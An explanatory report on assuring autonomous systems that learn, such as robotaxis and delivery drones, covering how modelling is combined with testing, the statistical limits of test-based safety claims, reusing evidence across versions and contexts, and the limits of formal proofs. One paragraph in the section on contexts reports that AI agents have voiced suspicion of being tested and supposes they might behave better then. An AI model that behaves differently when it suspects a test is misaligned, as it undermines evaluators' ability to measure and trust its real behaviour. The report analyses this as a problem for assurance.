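# Modelling and testing together over the life of an autonomous system that learns

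## What is being assured, and why modelling and testing are joined

An autonomous system is a machine that makes decisions, and often acts on them, without a person controlling it. Examples include a robotaxi choosing a gap in traffic and a delivery drone picking its own route. Autonomy comes in degrees. *Trustworthy Autonomous Systems through Verifiability* (Mousavi, Cavalcanti and colleagues, 2023) describes scales from aerospace and the car industry that run from level 1, where a person is essentially in control, to level 5, where the system makes every decision. It placed most deployed systems near the bottom, but robotaxis now sit near the top. Waymo, Alphabet's driverless-taxi company, puts its cars at level 4 and says they have driven more than 200 million miles with no human driver (*10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles*, 2026). Waymo had roughly 4,000 cars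 in October 2026 (Stumpf, *Waymo Plans To Have 20,000 Cars By The End Of 2027*, 2026).

A system can be autonomous without learning. A driverless train, for example, may follow rules that programmers wrote out in full. The harder cases contain learned components, whose behaviour comes from training data. Most of these components are neural networks, which turn inputs into outputs by arithmetic on large numbers of adjustable weights. *A Mapping of Assurance Techniques for Learning Enabled Autonomous Systems* (Ellis, Wigness and Fiondella, 2023) describes the usual arrangement in vehicles. A perception component builds a picture of the surroundings from sensor readings, a planning component uses that picture to plan a path, and the controls follow the path. In the less common "end-to-end" design, one network computes steering and torque directly from sensor readings.

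In conventional aircraft design, the designer derives each low-level requirement from a higher one and can explain the link, according to the *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance* from the FAA, the US aviation regulator. Nobody can do that for a learned component such as a neural network with thousands of weights. Inspecting the network's design therefore yields little evidence, and most of the evidence has to come from how the network behaves. Its behaviour on stored data is also a weak guide. Ellis and colleagues point out that a high score on a test set can mislead, because future inputs may not resemble past ones.

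### When the learning happens

The assurance engineers can give depends on when the system learns. In the simplest case, it learns only before release. Engineers train the component, freeze it and install it, and the FAA calls the result "learned AI". They can assess it once, as part of the design, and then monitor it in service. Most learned drone controllers work this way. Ren, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Agile Quadrotor Flight in the Real World*, note that developers typically train them in simulation, under deliberately varied conditions, and leave them unchanged in flight. While the controller stays fixed, batteries run down, hardware wears and the wind changes, so the drone ends up flying in conditions further from those of its training.

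Robotaxis learn by periodic retraining between versions. A version is the system as it stands between two changes to its software or learned components. Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes the company's cycle. Software called the Critic flags poor driving in the fleet's records. Waymo generates better alternatives, trains the driving software on them and tests the result in a simulator. The new version goes on the road only when the company's safety process finds no unreasonable risk. New cities and new vehicle types go through the same kind of review, according to Waymo's *Safe to Deploy* (2025). For aircraft, the FAA expects every retrained version to have its own assurance, so the time this takes limits how often a designer can update the system.

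A system that learns while in use is much harder to assure. Ren and colleagues built a quadrotor (a four-rotor drone) that starts with a cautious controller based on simple equations of flight. During flight, a small neural network learns the errors in those equations from the drone's own data. The software then retrains the controller on the corrected equations, starting from the drone's latest measured state, and the cycle repeats with data from the next stretch of flight. Peak speed rose from 2.0 to 7.3 metres per second within about 100 seconds. No outside reviewer could have examined the intermediate controllers in that time. The FAA likewise concludes that, because nobody can qualify each version of what it calls "learning AI", assurance has to address the learning itself. It regards this as a research topic and warns that such a system may adapt in ways that weaken its original safety.

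Designers can shrink the problem by restricting what may change. In *Neural-Fly Enables Rapid Learning for Agile Flight in Strong Winds* (2022), a neural network used 12 minutes of flight data to learn features common to many wind conditions. In the air, the software adjusted only the coefficients that mix those features. The drone flew precisely in winds of up to 43.6 kilometres per hour. The method has a mathematical guarantee of stability that covers this adaptation, though stable flight is a narrower property than safe delivery.

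### Model, test and assurance

A model, in this report, is a description of the system and its surroundings that engineers use to predict behaviour. It may be a set of equations, a state diagram or a simulator. Machine-learning engineers also call the neural network inside the system a model, but here it is called a learned component. Waymo, for example, says that its "Foundation Model" underlies both its driving software and its simulator. In this report's terms, the driving network is a learned component and the simulator is a model. Because both are built on the same network, a blind spot in that network could affect both, and testing in the simulator might then fail to expose it.

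A test means running the actual system, or its actual software, and observing the outcome. Running a robotaxi's real software in a simulator combines testing and modelling, because engineers test the software against a model of the street. They can learn a good deal about the software from such a run, but not whether real streets are like the simulated ones.

Assurance is confidence, justified by evidence, that a system will behave acceptably in a stated use. It does not mean zero risk. The FAA defines safety assurance as everything that provides sufficient justification "that the risks are acceptable". *Determining Absence of Unreasonable Risk* (Favarò, Schnelle and colleagues, 2025), a paper from Waymo, describes a readiness decision as an evaluation of the risk that remains in a new deployment. The confidence must also be specific to a context, which includes the place, the weather, the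 traffic and the people around the system. An approved use is a combination of use and context for which someone has judged the evidence sufficient.

### The argument for joining them

Bakirtzis, Carr and colleagues (2022), in *Dynamic Certification for Autonomous Systems*, argue that modelling and testing should be "intertwined throughout the system lifecycle". They want tests because the physical world contains things that engineers' assumptions leave out, and because a system that learns may have changed since it last passed. They want models because weather, light, road layout, other vehicles and the system's own internal state combine into more situations than anyone could stage, and a model helps engineers choose which to test first. Engineers can also build a model before the system exists. If they find a bad interaction between two parts at that stage, they can redesign the parts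 cheaply instead of adding a fix to a finished vehicle.

Bakirtzis and colleagues contrast this with static certification, in which assessors fix the tests in advance and apply them late, to a finished system whose design they take as given. They grant that testing is manageable when the target is known beforehand, but the method runs into trouble when an assumption behind the tests turns out to be false. In their alternative, dynamic certification, engineers and regulators keep revising the set of approved uses, and testing moves through three stages, from the laboratory to supervised real-world use, and can return to earlier stages. They concede that conventional certification already has stages and feedback, so the difference is narrower than the terms "static" and "dynamic" suggest. The remaining differences are that some of their tests are meant to find out how the system behaves, as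 well as to confirm that it passes, and that their specifications can stay partial.

Bakirtzis and colleagues argue that engineers can model a system that keeps learning if they leave some quantities open as parameters, to be estimated from data later, and refine or extend the model as results come in. Re-estimating a parameter is easy, but it works only when the change affects a parameter the model already contains. If retraining left a delivery drone with a new habit of hovering low over pavements, a new estimate of its radio failures would not reveal the habit. Someone would have to notice it in a test and add it to the model.

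They write that once testing and modelling agree, the process "has ensured that the system will behave acceptably and safely". This claim is stronger than their argument supports, because agreement covers only the tested conditions, and they accept in a footnote that guarantees may rest on incorrect assumptions. The article is also a proposal, with a small simulated example rather than a trial on a working system.

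Waymo's account of its experience gives the thesis some support, though the company has a service to promote. Waymo relies on simulation for rare events, such as a vehicle cutting across three freeway lanes. It found replays of recorded traffic insufficient because the other cars don't respond to the robotaxi, so it uses simulated traffic that reacts. It also holds that billions of simulated miles are no substitute for real driverless miles, which expose situations that may not show up in simulation or under human supervision.

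### The loop

Put in order, the work looks like this:

1. Build a model of the system and its surroundings.
2. Use the model to choose tests.
3. Run the tests on the real system or its real software.
4. Compare the results with the model's predictions.
5. Revise the model, and the system where it falls short.
6. Approve the uses and contexts that the evidence supports.
7. Monitor the system in service, checking that the model's assumptions still hold.
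8. Repeat when the system learns, its surroundings change or monitoring turns up a surprise.

Engineers can return to an earlier step at any point; a bad result at step 4 may lead them to redesign the system before they approve anything. With periodic retraining, each new version starts another pass through the loop. A system that learns in use needs part of the loop on board, running in seconds. The quadrotor that Ren and colleagues built already corrects its equations in flight and reuses them, but it does so to fly faster. Its only on-board equivalent of approval is the set of safety constraints that its designers wrote into the software.

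The ten-block drone is an invented example adapted from a scenario in Bakirtzis and colleagues. The drone crosses 10 blocks on each delivery. In each block, it loses its radio link with probability *p* and lands if it does. Each landing hits a ground robot with probability *q* = 0.02, and otherwise the drone flies on. Each collision counts as an incident, and the operator may have at most 1 incident per 100 deliveries.

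Checking whether the drone meets that limit takes both modelling and testing. Test flights are needed to measure *p*, because it depends on the neighbourhood. Dense concrete buildings weaken the signal, so the link should fail more often in a city than in a suburb. Lost links are easy to count, but collisions ought to be much rarer, and counting them directly would take a great many flights. The model lets the operator predict the collision rate from the measured *p*.

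### Who works on the problem

Several fields contribute to this work, and each brings a method with a known weakness. Specialists in formal verification use mathematics to prove properties of a system, or search all its possible states for dangerous ones. Ellis and colleagues observe that the number of states in a learning system makes such searches hard to scale. They add that it also undermines the estimates of reliability engineers, who calculate the chance of failure from operating data. Roboticists build the controllers and simulators. Safety engineers write the assurance case, a structured argument that links a safety claim to its evidence and assumptions, and regulators such as the FAA decide what to accept. Mousavi and colleagues, who work on verification within a £33 million British research programme, conclude that nobody should rely on a single approach. The Assured Autonomy programme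 of DARPA, the US defence research agency, paired formal methods at design time with monitoring in operation.

*Continuous Engineering for Trustworthy Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems*, by Bensalem, Katsaros and colleagues, describes the method of the European project FOCETA, which alternates between two phases. In one, engineers design the system and test it virtually, checking its simulated behaviour against formal specifications, which are requirements in a precise mathematical form. In the other, they deploy and operate it while monitoring software enforces safety properties and gathers information about the real environment. The phases repeat because a system with learned components has to handle an open environment. Designers of older safety-critical systems could treat the environment as largely static and predictable, as *What, Indeed, is an Achievable Provable Guarantee for Learning-Enabled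 Safety Critical Systems* (2023) explains.

The specifications link the phases. According to CORDIS's *Foundations for Continuous Engineering of Trustworthy Autonomy*, the FOCETA project's entry in the European Commission's research database, engineers use them first to make the requirements precise, then to decide whether a test run has passed, and finally as rules that monitors check during operation. The partners tried the approach on a self-parking car and a pump that controls the dose of an anaesthetic. For one parking scenario they combined five techniques for analysing requirements, five for testing at design time and five for monitoring or enforcement. That is a lot of techniques for one scenario, and although CORDIS credits FOCETA with a significant reduction in design and verification time, it gives no figure. The parking study used a chain of simulation tools and the pump study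 used a laboratory bench. FOCETA is therefore decent evidence that the tools work together, but much weaker evidence of how the cycle performs after years on public roads or in operating theatres.

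## How much testing alone can show

Suppose an operator knows only the results of the ten-block drone's test deliveries. The best possible result is no incidents, so the number of deliveries limits how safe the operator can claim the drone is.

The calculation starts from how lucky a bad drone would have to be. Let *r* be the highest failure rate the operator may accept, here 1 incident in 100 deliveries, or 0.01. A drone that fails at exactly this rate completes one delivery cleanly with probability 1 − *r*, and *n* in a row with probability (1 − *r*)ⁿ. A worse drone has a smaller chance. The operator picks a confidence level *C*, say 95%, and keeps flying until a drone at the limit would have had at most a 5% chance of so long a clean run. That means (1 − *r*)ⁿ must be no larger than 1 − *C*, and taking logarithms gives

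*n* = ln(1 − *C*) / ln(1 − *r*)

rounded up to a whole number. For the drone, ln 0.05 / ln 0.99 is 298.1, so the operator needs 299 incident-free deliveries. At 95% confidence the answer is always close to 3/*r*, and a limit ten times stricter takes about ten times as many deliveries.

If one incident occurs, the required total rises to 473 deliveries. Even a drone with a true rate of 1 incident in 200 deliveries, half the limit, would complete 299 deliveries without an incident only 22% of the time.

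The formula holds only if every delivery has the same chance of failure, the outcome of one does not affect the next, and the test deliveries resemble those the drone will make in service. These assumptions are a very small model of the drone and its surroundings, and they can be wrong. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (Zhao, Salako and colleagues, 2020) explains that 95% confidence means a run this long without a failure would happen at most 5% of the time if the failure rate were above the limit. It does not mean that the drone has a 95% probability of being safe. To work out that probability, the operator would need some estimate, made before the drone flew, of how likely it was to be safe.

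### Rare failures

Three hundred deliveries is manageable, but road deaths are much rarer than the drone's permitted incidents, so the same formula gives very large numbers. *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report by Kalra and Paddock from the research institute RAND, took the American rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles as the limit. Autonomous cars would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to demonstrate, with 95% confidence, that their death rate is within that limit. A test fleet of 100 cars, running day and night at an average of 25 miles per hour, would need about 12.5 years.

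Real fleets will have some deaths, and assessors will then want to estimate the death rate. With *x* deaths, the margin of error at 95% confidence is about 1.96/√*x* of the estimate, so an estimate good to within 20% takes about 96 deaths. At the human rate, that means 8.8 billion miles, or 400 years of driving for the same 100 cars. Safer cars would have to drive even further to produce as many deaths. Zhao and colleagues mention one death per 10 billion miles as a level that autonomous vehicles might eventually reach, and supporting that claim at 95% confidence would take about 30 billion miles without a death.

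Two papers made this argument in 1993, before there were robotaxis, about software in aircraft and other systems where a failure can kill. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, considered a system whose chance of failure on a 10-hour flight must be one in a billion. Such a system would run for an average of about 10 billion hours, or 1.14 million years, before failing. With 10,000 copies on test, the expected wait for the first failure would still be 114 years.

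Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, reached a similar result by another route. They imagined an observer who has no prior opinion about a program and watches it run for *t*₀ hours without failure. For this observer, the probability that the program runs a further *t* hours without failure is *t*₀/(*t*₀ + *t*). After 1,000 hours without failure, the chance of another 1,000 is one half. Anyone who wants even odds of a billion hours without failure must first watch a billion, or have strong reasons to trust the program before the test begins, in which case most of the confidence comes from those reasons rather than from the test.

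Engineers had hoped to shorten the wait by extrapolating from the debugging record, since a program fails less often as its faults are fixed. Butler and Finelli tried this on experimental data. In one program, the chance of failure per input fell from 98% after the first fix to less than 0.08% after the sixth. If that trend continued, engineers would have to remove 23 bugs to reach the one-in-a-billion requirement, and finding the last of them would take about 340,000 years of running. Littlewood and Strigini explain that the faults that cause frequent failures show up early, so later faults take longer to find and fixing each one removes less risk.

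For robotaxis, a comparable curve is the falling rate at which safety drivers take over from the software. Zhao and colleagues think extrapolating this curve is useful for planning but should not be used to support safety claims.

### A new version starts again

All these calculations assume that the system stays the same throughout the test. Strictly, a retrained drone is a new system, so incident-free deliveries made before the retraining don't count towards its total. Suppose the drone makes 40 deliveries a day and the operator retrains it every week. Each version makes 280 deliveries, 19 short of the 299 it needs. After a year the operator could have more than 14,000 incident-free deliveries, but no single version would have made enough of them.

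Under IEC 61508, an international standard for safety-related electronic systems, past use counts as evidence only if it involved an identical system under identical conditions. Salako, Strigini and Zhao (2021), in *Conservative Confidence Bounds in Safety, from Generalised Claims of Improvement*, report this rule and see some merit in the objection that it is too harsh, because small changes seldom do great damage to reliability. However, Littlewood and Strigini point out that a fix may introduce a new fault, and that nothing limits how much worse the program may become. They think the only way to gain high confidence in a fix is to run the changed program for a long time without seeing the fix cause a failure.

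Testing road vehicles in real traffic is expensive. In a survey of validation methods, Ebert and Weyrich (2019) rate it as highly effective because no other method is closer to the real world. They also note that most of the situations it produces are redundant, that its coverage is unclear, and that the only option after an update is to repeat the driving, which is inefficient.

Some updates need not reset the count. Zhao and colleagues describe a car with a simple safety subsystem that has no learned component and stops the car when something goes wrong. If that subsystem largely determines how often the whole car fails, small changes elsewhere may leave the overall failure rate roughly constant. They call this only a first approximation, since changing the learned components also changes which failures the safety subsystem has to catch. They would treat the failure rate as changed after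 a component is thoroughly retrained or a new software architecture is introduced.

### Carrying evidence from one version to the next

Bayesian statistics allows a middle course between discarding the old record and counting it in full. An assessor assigns a probability to each possible failure rate before the test (the prior), then updates these probabilities with the results. But nobody can justify an exact probability for every possible failure rate of a new drone, and when tests produce few failures or none, the answer depends heavily on the prior.

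Conservative Bayesian inference requires the assessor to state only what the evidence supports, for instance "I am 80% sure that the failure rate is below 1 in 1,000". Infinitely many priors fit such a statement. The method finds the one that gives the most pessimistic answer after the test results are taken into account, and the assessor reports that answer.

Littlewood, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *On Reliability Assessment When a Software-based System Is Replaced*, applied the method to an old system and a replacement that its engineers believe is better. Both systems do the same job in the same surroundings, and the tests are independent and representative of use. In one example, the assessor is 99% sure that the old system fails on at most 1 demand in 1,000, and 90% sure that the new one is no worse than the old. Before any tests, the worst-case expected failure probability of the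 new system is 11%, which is too high to be useful. It falls to 0.5% after ten tests without a failure, and to 0.104% after 1,000.

After that, the bound falls no further, however many tests the new system passes. It stays at 0.1%, the figure the assessor gave for the old system. The assessor has claimed nothing about lower failure rates, so the worst prior gives them zero probability, and no test result can raise a probability that starts at zero. An assessor can get a lower bound by justifying some confidence that the old system has no faults at all. With 50% confidence in that, the bound after 10,000 tests without a failure is below 4 in 100,000. Such confidence may be reasonable for a small program that shuts down a reactor, but it would be very hard to defend for a neural network that interprets street scenes.

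Littlewood and colleagues also warn that reusing an assessor's beliefs about an old system as the prior for a new one can be too optimistic, even if the new system is certainly no worse. All of the improvement might have occurred in the cases where the old system was terrible, leaving a new system that is mediocre. Repeated tests without a failure would soon rule out a terrible system, but a mediocre one could pass them. In one of their examples, the worst-case expected failure probability after 100,000 tests without a failure is about 2.6 in 100,000, while reusing the old beliefs gives about 0.9 in 100,000.

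For autonomous vehicles, Aghazadeh Chakherlou, Salako and Strigini (2022), in *Arguing safety of an improved autonomous vehicle from safe operation*, set out what an assessor must accept before the old version's trips can count towards the new one:

- Within each version, every trip has the same chance of failure, and trips are independent.
- Neither version has failed so far.
- The assessor has some stated confidence that each version meets a target *ε*, stricter than the required limit *r*.
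- With confidence *φ*, the new version is no worse than the old, however good the old one turns out to be.

The last condition does most of the work. If *φ* is greater than the confidence in the target, and the old version's clean record grows without limit, the assessor's confidence that the new version meets the limit approaches

*φ*(1 − *ε*)ⁿ / [*φ*(1 − *ε*)ⁿ + (1 − *φ*)(1 − *r*)ⁿ]

where *n* is the number of clean trips by the new version. In the worst case behind this formula, the new version either only just meets the target, with probability *φ*, or only just misses the limit.

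Suppose the drone's operator is 80% sure that any version has at most 1 incident in 1,000 deliveries, and 90% sure that retraining has not made the drone worse. If the old version has a very long clean record, the formula gives a starting confidence of 90% that the new version meets the 1-in-100 limit, rising above 95% after 83 clean deliveries. Without the old record, confidence would start at 80% and take 173 clean deliveries to pass 95%. These delivery counts are not directly comparable with the earlier 299, which was calculated without any prior confidence.

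Before the new version has flown, the formula reduces to *φ*. So even an endless clean record for the old version cannot make the operator more confident in the new version than in the claim that retraining did no harm.

The obvious source of that confidence is the history of earlier updates. Littlewood and Strigini give a formula that applies here. If a development method has succeeded *n* times out of *n*, and the observer began with no opinion about it, the probability that it succeeds next time is (*n* + 1)/(*n* + 2). Twenty harmless updates in a row would justify about 95% confidence in the next one, and 99.9% would take 998. The operator would also have to know that each of those updates was harmless, and establishing that raises the same problem.

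The words "however good the old one turns out to be" also matter. Salako and colleagues list six grounds for claiming that a new version or a new context is no worse. Some concern the particular system, such as adding an independent safety monitor or removing known defects without changing anything else. Another is that the team built the replacement with better methods, which usually produce better systems. Because this last claim is about systems in general, a long record without failures can weaken it. Such a record suggests that the old system was an unusually good example of its kind, so the new one is less likely to be as good. In one case that Aghazadeh Chakherlou and colleagues plot, confidence in the new version rises with the old version's record up to about 500 million failure-free demands and then falls.

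Retraining fits the weaker claim better. Correcting one line of a program leaves the other lines unchanged, but retraining can alter weights throughout a neural network. An operator might know that most retrained versions improve on their predecessors without knowing whether this one does. Some updates are meant to improve speed or comfort, and Aghazadeh Chakherlou and colleagues note that an update made to improve performance need not improve safety. Their method is mathematically sound, but for a retrained robotaxi its crucial input still depends largely on judgement.

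### Why results from one context say little about another

A system's failure rate depends on the context in which it operates. To express this rate, Salako and colleagues multiply how often each type of situation occurs by the chance of failure in that situation, then add the results. The drone's overall rate can therefore change if some situations become more or less common, even if the drone itself stays the same.

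Suppose the drone has an incident on 0.2% of suburban deliveries and 1.6% of city ones. If 5% of its test deliveries are in the city, its overall rate is 0.27%, well within the limit. A run of 299 deliveries would include about 15 in the city, and there is a 79% chance that all 15 would be completed without incident. If the operator then moves the drone to a route where 80% of deliveries are in the city, the rate rises to 1.3%, which is over the limit. There would have been little sign of this in the test record.

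One remedy is to estimate a separate failure rate for each kind of situation, as *CUBICS* (2026) does for the learned components of autonomous vehicles. This stops a good average from hiding a dangerous context, but it takes more testing. To show the 1-in-100 limit in each of ten contexts, with no evidence shared between them, the operator would need 2,990 clean deliveries instead of 299.

Evidence from one context can sometimes be reused in another, under the same kind of assumption that links versions. *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao, 2026) gives a numerical example of a car that has driven through autumn and winter and now faces spring and summer in the same city, with its software unchanged. Difficult scenarios, such as those with rain or poor visibility, make up 14% of the total in the colder months and 9% in the warmer ones.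 On that basis the assessor is 90% confident that the car will be no less safe in summer. With that confidence, 1,000 failure-free winter scenarios count for about as much as 120 summer ones, so most of the evidence is lost even when the change is favourable and the city is the same. The assessor could not make this argument for a car going from summer into winter. The method also does not yet cover a change of software and context together, which is what a robotaxi company faces when it retrains its cars for a new city.

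A test can be a distinct context for a system that recognises it. This is now a practical concern with AI agents, which are programs built on large language models that carry out tasks for their users. Some agents have written, during an evaluation, that they suspected the task was a test. This does not establish that the suspicion changed their behaviour. But if an agent does behave better when it suspects a test, its failure rate will be lower under test than at work, and more test runs will give a more precise estimate of the test rate without correcting that difference.

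### What large fleets can settle

Despite these limits, there may be no substitute for testing to check whether a whole system works. In *Trustworthy Autonomous System Development*, Sifakis and Harel (2022) argue that simulation and testing are the only realistic ways to validate a whole autonomous system, because such systems are too complex for traditional model-based engineering and no rigorous techniques exist for validating end-to-end learned designs. Their argument still leaves a role for models, since simulators are themselves models and, they add, existing testing theory depends on models to define what the tests should cover. They think autonomous systems will need much more powerful modelling and testing techniques than engineers have now.

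The RAND figures also look more achievable than they did in 2016. In *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a post to a system-safety mailing list, Jones (2025) calls the 400-year estimate "just silly" because it assumes only 100 cars. Jones calculates that 100,000 cars driving an hour a day, 250 days a year, would cover 8.8 billion miles in 14 years. The objection is partly fair. If each of Waymo's roughly 4,000 cars drove eight hours a day at 25 miles per hour, the fleet would cover 275 million miles in less than a year, but 8.8 billion miles would still take about 30 years.

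Waymo's 200 million driverless miles can show more about common outcomes than about rare ones. The table uses the American benchmarks in Kalra and Paddock.

| Outcome | Human drivers, per 100 million miles | Clean miles needed for 95% confidence | Expected in 200 million miles at the human rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reported crashes | 190 | 1.6 million | 380 |
| Reported injuries | 77 | 3.9 million | 154 |
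| Deaths | 1.09 | 275 million | 2.2 |

Two hundred million miles is ample for estimating crash and injury rates. A fleet that injured people at half the human rate would record about 77 injuries over that distance, with a margin of error of about 17 either way, compared with 154 at the human rate. Choosing a fair comparison is harder. National averages include rural roads and motorways, while Waymo serves selected cities, and Kalra and Paddock cite a study suggesting that 60% of crashes may go unreported. A sound comparison needs human drivers on similar streets and the same definition of a crash.

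A fleet exactly as dangerous as human drivers would cover 200 million miles without a death about 11% of the time, so even a record of no deaths over that distance would not show with 95% confidence that a fleet is safer than they are. Because only about two deaths would be expected, one fatal collision more or less changes the result substantially, as does the decision whether to count a death that another driver caused. Jones makes the related point that most fatal crashes involve two cars, and that the human-driven one may be at fault.

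Developers can also treat early service as part of the test. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026) describes "confidence bootstrapping", in which a company deploys its vehicles in stages. The company limits exposure while its operating record is short, and each period of safe operation supports a stronger prediction about the next.

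A large fleet reduces the problem of changing versions for common outcomes but doesn't remove it. Suppose the 4,000 cars receive new software every six weeks. At the rate assumed above, each version drives about 34 million miles. Human drivers would injure about 26 people over that distance, so six weeks would usually be enough to distinguish a version that halved the injury rate from human drivers. The expected number of deaths is 0.4, too few to judge a single version by. Injury counts are only a partial substitute, because an update could prevent many minor collisions and still introduce a rare, fatal mistake.

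The company could pool the miles from all its versions and get a much firmer estimate of the death rate. That estimate would average over software that has mostly been replaced, so it would be good evidence about how well the company develops and releases software but weaker evidence about the version now on the road.

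## What a model leaves out

The operator of the ten-block drone needed 299 clean deliveries to support one claim about one version. A model gives an answer much faster. If the drone loses its link in 5% of blocks, it lands about 10 × 0.05 = 0.5 times per delivery. Each landing has a 0.02 chance of hitting a robot, so there are about 0.01 collisions per delivery, which is the limit of 1 incident per 100 deliveries. The drone in the model is therefore safe enough as long as *p*, the chance of losing the link in a block, is no more than 5%. More test flights would not make this arithmetic more certain.

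A guarantee about the real drone combines a claim about the model (the modelled drone stays within the limit) with a claim about the world (real deliveries go the way the model describes). Mathematics can settle the claim about the model. Only observation can support the claim about the world, and it can never settle that claim completely because nobody can observe every future delivery. Every guarantee that rests on a model combines these two kinds of claim, whether the model is a line of arithmetic or a simulator of a whole city.

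### Proofs and the world

On 5 October 1960, the American early-warning station at Thule, Greenland, reported a large group of Soviet missiles heading for the United States. The moon had risen and was reflecting the station's radar signals. Officials doubted the report, partly because the system was new and the Soviet leader was in New York. In *The Limits of Correctness*, Brian Cantwell Smith (1985) argued that proving the software correct would not have prevented the false alarm.

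Smith argues that people form a model of a problem, then write both the program and its specification in terms of that model. A proof of correctness shows that any system obeying the program will satisfy the specification. It therefore compares two descriptions based on the same model, and Smith proposed calling the result "relative consistency" instead of correctness. If the designers at Thule had not thought of the moon, both the specification and the program would have omitted it, and the proof could still have succeeded. Testing the software in a simulator could have exposed the omission only if the simulator's designers had thought of the moon. Designers cannot solve this problem by modelling everything, because a model is only manageable if it leaves most things out.

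Smith still saw value in proofs. Attempting one forces designers to spell out their model, and they often find mistakes while doing so. But people mostly accept a program because it has worked reliably for a long time in its real setting, and a proof is "at best added insurance" on top of that record.

The philosopher James Fetzer (1988) argued more broadly in *Program verification* that verification could not, even in theory, be a completely reliable way to guarantee how programs perform. He reasoned that mathematicians can prove things about an algorithm because it is an abstract structure, but a program running on a computer is a physical process, and knowledge of physical processes is always uncertain.

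Ten computer scientists replied angrily in *Editorial Process Verification* (Ardis, Basili and colleagues, 1989). They called Fetzer's article "ill-informed, irresponsible, and dangerous" and said he was attacking a straw man, because researchers in the field did not promise absolute guarantees. Fetzer answered that Tony Hoare, one of the field's founders, had promised just that. Hoare had called programming an exact science, in which all the consequences of running a program can be deduced from its text. The mathematician Richard Dudley later pointed out that the quotation in circulation omitted the words "in any given environment". The logician Jon Barwise, who had repeated the shortened version, replied that the missing words did not resolve the matter, since "environment" could mean the real surroundings or a mathematical model of them.

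Other critics accepted the gap between model and machine but argued about its size. Barwise (1989), in *Mathematical Proofs of Computer System Correctness*, reports two of these replies. Bevier, Young and a different Smith held that a physical logic gate behaves so much like its mathematical counterpart that the difference hardly matters. Dobson and Randell held that observers can refute the hypothesis that a program will run correctly but can never prove it, though a proof rules out certain kinds of error. Ladkin (2019), in *Fetzer*, objected that Fetzer had ignored specifications. Ladkin argued that verification cannot be impossible, because any program provably meets a specification with no requirements. This argument is logically valid but doesn't help anyone who wants to rely on the program, and Ladkin adds that engineers must also check that the specification is right.

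Barwise's own answer is the most useful one for autonomous systems. He treats program verification as applied mathematics, so its conclusions are only as good as the fit between model and world. Fetzer's argument applies equally to the calculations behind a bridge, which people reasonably trust, so it cannot show that any particular proof is untrustworthy. Barwise thought that models of computers fit unusually well. Models of a computer's surroundings and users are much worse, because they have to cover human behaviour and unexpected situations. A robotaxi's designers, for example, have no model of pedestrians as good as their model of the chip.

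### Bugs in verified software

*An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems* (Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues, 2017) reports 16 bugs in three distributed systems that their developers had already proved correct. These systems are programs that run on several computers and coordinate copies of the same data.

| Location | Bugs | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Unverified code linking the verified program to the network and disk | 11 | A server expected a whole request to arrive in one read, and crashed when only part of it did |
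| Verification tools | 3 | A tool reported success after the proving software had crashed |
| Specifications | 2 | A specification allowed the system to carry out a duplicated request twice |
| Verified protocols | 0 | None found in more than eight months |

The proofs worked for the protocols they covered. Fonseca and colleagues searched for bugs in the verified protocols and found none, while users and developers of four unverified systems had reported 12 protocol bugs in a single year. Most of the 16 bugs they did find came from false assumptions about the surroundings of the verified code. One program relied on an algorithm that assumes a reliable network, but sent its messages by a method that can lose or duplicate them. The bugs in the verification tools, by contrast, could have led developers to believe a false claim about the model itself.

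The study covered only three research prototypes and may have missed bugs. It does support combining proof with testing. The bugs lay in interface code, typically a few hundred lines long, so the researchers could leave the verified code alone and test the rest. Their test toolkit detects 13 of the 16 bugs, although they designed it after finding them. The prototypes also had simple surroundings, mainly an operating system and a network. A delivery drone's surroundings offer many more opportunities for a false assumption.

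### Six kinds of model error

The easiest error to repair is a wrong parameter. Smith saw a tractor caught halfway across a junction when the lights changed, because they were timed for a faster vehicle. The model behind the lights correctly included crossing time but used the wrong value for it. An operator who used a suburban estimate of *p* for city deliveries would make the same mistake, and could correct it by measuring *p* in the city.

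The model at Thule had no variable for the moon. Measuring its existing parameters better would not have helped, because somebody first had to realise that the moon mattered.

A false assumption of independence is harder to spot, because every number in the model may be correct. Engineers often fit two kinds of sensor so that each can detect what the other misses. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) gives the usual rule that if each fails at most once in *n* cases, and the failures are independent, both fail together at most once in *n*² cases. By this rule, two sensors that each miss 1 obstacle in 1,000 would both miss only 1 in a million. But if a tenth of each sensor's failures happen in heavy fog that blinds both, they both miss about 1 obstacle in 10,000, a hundred times as many.

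The model of the ten-block drone has the same weakness, because it multiplies the average chance of losing the link by the average chance of hitting a robot. Suppose five blocks are built up and busy, with *p* at 8% and *q* at 3.5%, and five are open and quiet, with *p* at 2% and *q* at 0.5%. The averages are still 5% and 2%, but the drone has about 1.4 incidents per 100 deliveries, which exceeds the limit even if the operator measured both averages perfectly.

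A model can also leave out an actor. Smith describes another false alarm, in which an operator mistakenly loaded a training tape of a simulated Soviet attack onto a spare computer. When the main computer developed a fault, the spare took over automatically, and staff briefly believed the attack was real. A model of radars, missiles and computers would have left out the person who loads the tapes, just as a model of a robotaxi and its street can leave out the remote operator who advises the car. Even when a model includes the right people, their behaviour may change. Dalrymple and colleagues give the example of human drivers becoming more aggressive around autonomous vehicles as they get used to them.

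If the requirement is wrong, a successful proof establishes something nobody wanted. Smith imagines a program that must split a number *C* into *A* and *B* so that *A* × *B* = *C*. The programmer proves that it does, enters 14 expecting 2 and 7, and gets 1 and 14. If the programmer then rules out 1, the program may return −1 and −14. The drone's limit has a similar flaw if it counts only collisions with ground robots as incidents, because a drone that landed on people could still meet the limit.

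Nancy Leveson, one of the ten who signed the letter against Fetzer, later wrote that "virtually all accidents involving software stem from unsafe requirements", in a column quoted by the blogger egdaylight. Tools that translate plain-language requirements into formal ones do not yet solve this problem. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026), a survey of 38 studies on verifying the plans of AI agents, finds that these tools usually get the grammar right but often get the meaning wrong. A proof built on such a translation can give false assurance.

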